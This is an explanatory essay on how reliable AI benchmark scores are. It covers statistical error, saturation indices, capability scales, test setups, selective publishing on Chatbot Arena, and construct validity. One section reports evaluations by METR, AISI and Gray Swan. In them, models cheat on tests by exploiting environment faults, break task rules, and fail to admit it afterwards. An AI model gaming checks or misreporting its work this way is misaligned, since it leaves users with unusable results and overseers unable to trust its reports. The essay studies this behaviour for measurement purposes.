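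Comparing two models question by question is usually more precise than comparing their totals, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. Suppose two models score 92% and 90% on the same 1,000 questions. From the totals alone, the gap has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck. But if the models disagree on only 40 questions, and the leader is right on 30 of them, the standard error falls to 0.6 points and the lead is very unlikely to be luck. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller this way.

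Repeated answers can also make a result look more certain than it is. A tester who treats ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results will get too small a standard error. According to *evalci* (2026), the correct standard error can be more than three times the one researchers typically report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

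### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stagnation from saturation. A benchmark has stagnated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. It is saturated if those scores are also near the highest the benchmark allows, which may be below 100% if some questions are faulty. The definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

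Stagnation can end when better models arrive. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which models clustered well below the maximum score for a time. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on it, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues chose 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly from the reports that AI companies publish with their models. For each one they took the five highest scores they could find and calculated a saturation index, S:

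R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that gap

S = e^(−R²)

S is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high on 14 of those.

The index measures only the gap, so it doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, one of the highest, although the best models scored only about 79% on it. The researchers describe this as stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore become useful again without changes to their questions.

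The index also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They make the unusual choice of replacing the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Suppose the first and fifth models score 92% and 90% on such a test. With 32 questions, the standard error of the gap is 7.2 points, R is 0.28 and S is 0.93, which is very high saturation. With all 1,000, the standard error is 1.3 points, R is 1.56 and S is 0.09, which is low.

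The same recalculation changes the conclusion for most of the researchers' example benchmarks. The last column shows S calculated with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S as published | S with all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
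| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.0001 |

Akhtar and colleagues say they use the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full number of questions would make the largest benchmarks look unsaturated mainly because of their size. They also found that the choice hardly affects the order of the benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category. They say most changes are to a neighbouring category, though three of the five benchmarks in the table move by two or more.

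This defence supports using the index to rank benchmarks, but not the claim that nearly half are saturated. A longer test can detect smaller gaps, so its low index value isn't a mistake. But some noise, such as differences in how companies run the test, doesn't shrink as questions are added, and using the full number of questions leaves it out. Measuring that noise would give a better correction than taking a square root.

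The saturation categories don't always match the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With all 1,000 questions, the gap between 92% and 90% counts as low saturation but falls below that threshold. LiveCodeBench's published saturation value is high, but the gap between its first and fifth models is 2.9 ordinary standard errors, which is above the threshold.

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rated 158 benchmarks by how well each separates models, how much room remains above current scores and how many capable models have published results on it. Humanity's Last Exam came first and GSM8K 140th. The rating doesn't take the number of questions into account. To measure separation, they counted two models as different if their scores differed by more than 2% of the gap between the best and worst scores. On HumanEval, where they had scores for only four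 models, that threshold is less than the value of one problem, so any difference counts. HumanEval got a perfect mark for separation, even though a few lucky answers could reorder the models.

### Which benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues also tested several common beliefs about what keeps a benchmark useful.

| Feature | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Under two years or over five | 43% saturated against 55% |
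| Access | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| Who wrote it | Experts, or crowdworkers and software | Expert-written ones less saturated at similar ages |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual ones less saturated, but also younger |
| Answer format | 28 with fixed options, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Wording | 14 built from templates, 46 not | No significant difference |
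| Popularity | Citations | No significant link once age is taken into account |

The age trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the features together. They suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test. A simpler explanation is that older tests were written to challenge weaker models, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The other consistent predictor was length; longer benchmarks were less saturated. This result is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S.

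The finding on private tests is weak, since four benchmarks are too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy. Keeping the questions private may prevent leaks but not saturation, because a model that has learned the subject will do well on questions it has never seen.

Expert-written tests lasted longer, but this evidence isn't strong either. The groups of tests differed in age, which the researchers warn may explain part of the result. One of their two examples of a durable expert-written benchmark is ARC-AGI, but GPT-5.6 has since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI's first two versions.

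### When saturation is good news

If a test is valid and its questions haven't leaked, scores near the ceiling mean that models can largely do the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore call saturation neutral. The best score in the 2021 paper that introduced MATH was 6.9%, while the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data all scored above 98% on MATH-500, a selection of its problems. Some of this rise is probably due to contamination, which they list as a known fault of MATH-500. But scores on harder mathematics tests have risen too, so much of the gain is probably real.

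A saturated benchmark can still show that a new model has the ability it tests, or that an update has damaged that ability, but not how much further the ability goes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that this is a problem for safety, because low scores on a hard enough test are evidence that a model can't yet do something dangerous. It predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous abilities.

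Anthropic had this problem in September 2026 with a test of whether its Mythos 5.1 model could run campaigns to influence people. A version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test "appears saturated". If so, a much more capable model might have scored about the same.

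### How fast hard tests have filled up

Several benchmarks that were difficult in early 2025 are now easy for the best models, or well on the way.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Recent score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 39% when introduced in 2023 | 93% in June 2026 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | About 10% in early 2025 | 94% in September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in over 100 subjects | 8% in January 2025 | 53% in June 2026 |
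| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 0.4% in spring 2026 | 7.8% in July 2026 |

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the June figures for Claude Fable 5, and newer models have come out since. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already described GPQA as clearly saturated.

The 8% on Humanity's Last Exam was low partly because the organisers automatically rejected any question that the models of the time answered correctly, as Live Science explains in *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and experts cut them to 2,500. Some of the earliest gains may therefore have come from questions that the models had got wrong by chance, although this can't explain a rise to 53%.

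Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder tests. The best model scored 12% in November 2026 on GDPx, which covers fields such as chip design, biology and law (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Epoch AI suggests making new tests harder by using images, longer tasks, work that is difficult to grade or problems that human experts can't solve, but says all of these take more time and money than the old format.

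Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why test-makers have to keep spending money. A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, because then some pass and others fail. As models improve, only the hardest questions still separate them, and few people can write those. Long tasks also need skilled people to attempt them for comparison. The post on upper bounds calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, and the benchmark might be saturated before it was finished.

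High costs favour tests with few tasks, which brings back sampling error. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, now lists Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. The firm's current set includes a test with 66 command-line tasks and another with 40 physics problems. At a score of 50%, their standard errors are about 6 and 8 percentage points. Running every task three or five times reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the sampling error from using so few tasks. METR's estimates for long tasks have very wide confidence intervals for similar reasons.

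Replacing old tests also makes progress harder to track, because scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. When Artificial Analysis swapped three older benchmarks for new ones in January 2026, the top score on its combined index fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, although the models hadn't got worse.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

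The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines 41 of them. The method resembles the formula that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, but it treats each benchmark as a unit and adds a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models more sharply but over a narrower range of ability.

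When the same model is tested on several benchmarks, its scores show how their difficulties compare. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second. The second must be about 10 points harder. If another model was tested only on the second benchmark and scored 50%, its ability is about 10 points higher than the first model's. Epoch AI's software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, and gives a 90% interval for each model's ability.

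A score on the index has no meaning by itself, because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

### What the index assumes

The biggest assumption is that a single number can describe a model's ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this isn't true but find it a useful approximation. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained an average of 71% of the variation.

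The exceptions suggest that companies specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises a further difficulty, that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, such as ARC-AGI-3, on which people reliably score above 90%. The post therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

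The formula also assumes that a perfect model would score 100% and that a benchmark is equally hard for every generation of models. If 6% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model scores 94%. With a slope of 0.2, its estimated ability would be only about 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Leaked questions make later models look more able than they are. Combining many benchmarks reduces these errors if the errors are unrelated across benchmarks, but not if developers optimise for most of the tests at once.

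### When most of the component tests are saturated

The scale has no maximum, but it becomes much less precise when models do well on nearly every test. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.2 points of ability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 3.5. At that level, one more right answer in a hundred, which might be luck, changes the estimate by more than half the number of points that once corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The estimate then depends mostly on the few tests where models can still improve, and on whatever skills those tests happen to measure.

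Adding harder benchmarks helps only if some models score in the middle range on both the old and the new ones. Suppose every model that took both tests scored 98% on the old one and 2% on the new one, and both tests have slopes of 0.2. The formula puts the new test 39 points higher on the scale. With scores of 99% and 1%, the difference would be 46 points. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimated the difficulty of its newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them.

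Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing. A model that scored above 90% on every component test would therefore get no rating until it had taken harder ones.

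## How much of a score comes from the test setup or from cheating?

Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and report different scores. They may word the instructions differently, let the model write more before it answers, use a different scaffold (the software around the model) or reach the model through different companies' servers. A score therefore depends on the prompt, settings, scaffold, computing budget, provider and grader as well as the model, but leaderboards often show only the model's name.

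### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark, with 198 science questions and four options for each. Even so, the four testing programs compared in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* all word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When the researchers varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. This is weak evidence that the settings mattered, because 6 points is about 12 answers and scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same.

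Scaffolds make a bigger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15. The Decoder reads the scores on Epoch AI's chart as ranging from about 55% to 72%. By comparison, the best score on this benchmark rose only six points in the six months before OpenAI's first audit of it. Scaffolds have an especially large effect on weaker models' scores.

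Testers can usually compare models by running them all in the same simple scaffold. To find out how much a model can do, they need the best product available for it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, but the score then partly reflects that product's quality. Epoch AI warns that adjusting the scaffold separately for each model also risks fitting the scaffold to the test.

Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, so testers often pay one of many providers to run it. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some of its 15 providers and below 40% through others.

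Part of the gap came from failed requests. Some providers returned an error when they received too many requests, and others sent back empty or unfinished text. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times before counting it as wrong. Under that rule, a model that would get 80% of the questions right scores 40% if half its answers are missing. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score, but a tester who doesn't could blame the model for the provider's errors. The errors affected GLM-4.6, a fairly new model at the time, more than established ones such as Qwen3, and new models are the ones people most want scores for.

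A score can also depend on a second language model. Some benchmarks use one to mark written answers, and Tau-bench, which tests how well a model helps customers, uses one to play the customer. Replacing this second model can noticeably change the tested model's score.

### When a company changes its own method

Even scores from the same company are hard to compare if the company changed its test setup between them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026) traces how Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 489 of the 500 tasks with three tools, one of them for planning. For Claude 4, Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged the results over 25 trials, then went back to five trials for Mythos and Opus 4.7, with reasoning at its maximum.

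Averaging over more trials only reduces the noise, while more reasoning usually raises the score. Leaving out tasks could raise or lower it. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23.

Extra computing can raise a score more than a new model does. On one benchmark, R&D World reports a score of 88.0 for GPT-5.5 and 88.8 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 91.9 when it ran in a mode that divides the work among several subagents. That mode added 3.1 points, nearly four times the 0.8 points gained from the new model. A buyer who compares the 91.9 with a rival's single-agent score is partly comparing how much computing each company used.

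### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can also run several tests and decide afterwards which results to publish. Suppose five versions of a model are equally good, and luck moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points above the models' true level. With 20 versions, the highest score will on average be about 3.7 points above it.

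Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will probably come out ahead on about ten. Either model's developer can then make it look better by publishing accurate scores from only the tests it won.

The best-documented dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on votes. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their games:

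chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, ignoring ties, and a lead of 100 means about 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no private tests by academic groups and suspect that only some developers knew the option existed.

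In the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a company that tests 20 versions and keeps the best gains about 50 points. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator LMArena, gives a much smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as the published model collected new votes. LMArena also objected to an earlier simulation that gave a gain of 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* explains that this simulation drew the scores from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose. The revised paper simulates votes instead, although one of its summaries still mentions a gain of about 100 points from ten versions.

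The two simulations also made different assumptions about the versions' ability. LMArena's operators gave every version the same ability, so their 11 points come from luck alone. Singh and colleagues describe versions that differ in ability, so part of their 50 points comes from finding a better model. LMArena considers that part a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

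This defence works only if the chosen version is better in general, not just at pleasing the site's voters. With Llama 4, the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was customised to appeal to human preferences. They added the public version to the site and changed their rules. By September 2025, LMArena's policy limited the leaderboard to generally available models.

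Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves, submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can withdraw the lower-scoring copy and publish the other moves up four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

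The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators' first public reply didn't address this kind of cherry-picking. Their longer response partly addresses it. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, they would mark its score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after its release. New votes remove the luck from a score, but they can't restore the results of the versions that the developer withdrew.

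Private testing also gives a company more user requests to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The result still resembles the gains from training on the test task.

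Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own site. The operators also say they published their testing policy in March 2024 and any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for.

### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence. If the company tried only one version, a lead of about 1.64 standard errors passes the usual test at the 5% level. If it picked the best of 27 versions whose leads varied independently, it would need a lead of about 2.9 standard errors.

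Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so testing them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing as many unrelated models would. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related versions count as 5 to 19 independent ones. Nobody outside the company can measure how similar its unpublished versions were, so the method gives a range of answers, each based on a stated assumption.

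They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 leads of one model over the next, 391 were too small to be evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even if nobody had tested any hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The order of neighbouring models was already largely noise, so secret testing could do little to make most of these leads less reliable. A model near the top may still be clearly better than one a hundred places lower. Of the three leads that were large enough, one would no longer count as evidence if the developer had tried three or more versions. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors still counted after every adjustment the researchers show.

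### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a tester who reports every run in full has to decide how to score cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, using software tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task disallowed, instead of solving the problem. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

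METR worked out the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks it completes as intended? |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How does it do when it doesn't cheat? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks it passes by any means? |

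A model's score can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task properly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester drops those four runs and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success.

None of these is necessarily the rate at which the model could do the task honestly. That rate depends on what would have happened in the four runs if cheating had been impossible. Counting those runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed every time, counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time, and dropping them assumes that it would have done as well as in the other six. Even the last assumption, which sounds the most reasonable, is wrong if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

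By default, METR counts cheating as failure. This suits a user who wants the work done as requested, because a run that cheats is no use to them even if the model could have done the job. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how hard the tests are to cheat on.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour estimate has a narrower interval but depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any it missed counts as honest success. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different setup might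 have changed all three estimates.

How Sol compares with its rivals depends on which rule is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Under the second rule, Sol would be well ahead of both. METR judged Sol to be not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

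### How often models cheat

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it without being prompted to. The tests in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The model may attack only some parts of the system, and AISI counted any step outside the rules as cheating. One model kept trying a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, until it set off a security alert at AISI.

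The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. Sol had stood out in METR's tests but did not here, so a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and thinks how developers train a model matters more.

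These rates are a poor guide to how much cheating raises scores, because some attempts fail and sometimes the model would have passed anyway. If a model cheats in 12% of its runs, half of these attempts succeed without anyone noticing, and none of the 12% would have passed without cheating, its score is 6 points too high. AISI reads the records of its runs by hand before it publishes results, and as far as it knows, no cheating has got past it. But it used another language model to find the attempts, and that model can miss some, so the true rates of cheating may be higher.

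Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models AISI tested did not always admit trying to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

The security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison in December 2026. It put each model through 25 scenarios where the model could pass a check without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

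The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to depend on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, but the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% might, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. Many tasks on ordinary benchmarks may offer no easy way to cheat, so the rates don't mean that 62.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's passes on those benchmarks are false.

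Gray Swan thinks models often learn to cheat in training, when a developer rewards them for passing a check and they find a way to pass it without doing the work. It argues in its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. A model that cheats at 0.8% of opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

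### Scores that are too low

A poor setup can also hide what a model can do. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench through MiniMax's own programming interface than through the standard one that most testers use. MiniMax has an interest in the higher number, but OpenAI also reports a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its own newer interface. A tester who connects every model in the same way for fairness may therefore put some at a disadvantage.

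Too small a token budget has a similar effect. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs room for more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond questions properly. It excluded providers that set a lower limit, because it would otherwise have marked unfinished answers as wrong. Another provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high. A tester might have concluded that longer reasoning doesn't help.

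Underestimating an old model makes its successor look like a bigger advance than it is. Suppose a model scores 50% in a bad scaffold but could have scored 65% in a good one, and the next model scores 70% in the good one. The published gain is 20 points, but only 5 of those points come from the new model.

A score that is too low matters most when people use it to rule out a danger. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol partly to judge whether it could fully automate AI research, and concluded that it could not. To help METR test the model's full abilities, OpenAI supplied a version without some of the usual restrictions, instructions for running it in OpenAI's own scaffold, and access to its raw reasoning. Without such help, a model may fail a task only because the tester didn't know how to run it well. A low score is therefore much better evidence of inability if the testers tried several scaffolds and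 gave the model plenty of time.

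## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

The paper that introduced GSM8K presented its school math problems as a way to probe reasoning. Even if no questions leaked and a model didn't cheat, a high score might show only that the model is good at school math. Psychologists face the same problem with personality tests, because nobody can observe a personality directly and compare it with the test result. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

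*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to show how a test-maker can check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. The first step is to define the ability. GSM8K's makers traced the difficulty of their problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so anyone who wants to measure only the reasoning has to separate the two, perhaps by rating how much of each skill every problem needs. The definition can also exclude behaviour that doesn't count as reasoning, such as repeating a memorised answer.

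The tasks also have to represent everything the definition covers. School word problems leave out many kinds of reasoning, such as weighing conflicting witness statements. Even a mathematics test can leave out parts of mathematics. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with awkward numbers.

The test-maker must also rule out other explanations for a score. A model could get a GSM8K problem right from memory, or it could reason correctly and still get the answer wrong by multiplying badly. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator to avoid such errors. Bean and colleagues propose that the benchmark let every model answer with an expression, such as 3 × 17 + 4, which the scoring software would then calculate.

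Finally, a benchmark's scores should agree with independent evidence of the ability. If GSM8K measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests, and its scores should correlate less strongly with scores on a trivia quiz. If both correlations were equally strong, GSM8K scores might instead reflect how much text each model had trained on.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math, but want more clarity when people say it also measures logical reasoning. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* makes a more careful claim. A high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, it says, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research by itself.

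### How benchmark papers define and sample

To find out how often test-makers take such steps, Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each of these, one expert answered a fixed list of questions about the ability, the tasks, the metric and the claims.

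| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks deliberately to cover a defined range | 55.2% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used only tasks that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
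| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Most papers had a definition, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people. So only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is a smaller problem than a missing one, because readers can at least see it and reject it.

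Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the same answer for about 76% of papers. They probably agreed more often on whether a paper used a statistical test than on whether a definition was contested, so the 16.0% figure is likely one of the more reliable ones. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may include many of the tests they quote when launching a model.

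*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission's research centre. It searched only for publications that mainly criticise benchmarks, so its nine categories show what critics worry about but not how common each problem is. One category is construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. For example, a benchmark may use English-language material to represent culture as a whole. Such mistakes could affect regulation, because the EU's AI Act relies partly on benchmarks to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

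Eriksson and colleagues began their search with a 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues, who objected to treating any benchmark as a test of general ability. Their main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street children's book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. They argued that no benchmark can do this, because it holds a limited set of tasks chosen for a particular purpose. Adding more tasks makes a benchmark broader but doesn't answer this objection, since nobody has a complete list of tasks from which to draw a representative sample.

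### The same problems in an obscure language

One way to test construct validity is to change a task without changing the ability it requires. If the score falls, it depended partly on something else. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a finding that reordering the answer options, which wouldn't affect someone who knew the answers, can lower accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%.

Sharma and Chopra make a much larger change by requiring the model to write programs in five deliberately strange languages. Their 80 problems range from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and the model must solve each one in all five languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play. All five languages can in principle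 express any program that Python can.

The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best score in any of the strange languages was 11.2%, even though the models had the full documentation. No model solved a problem in these languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

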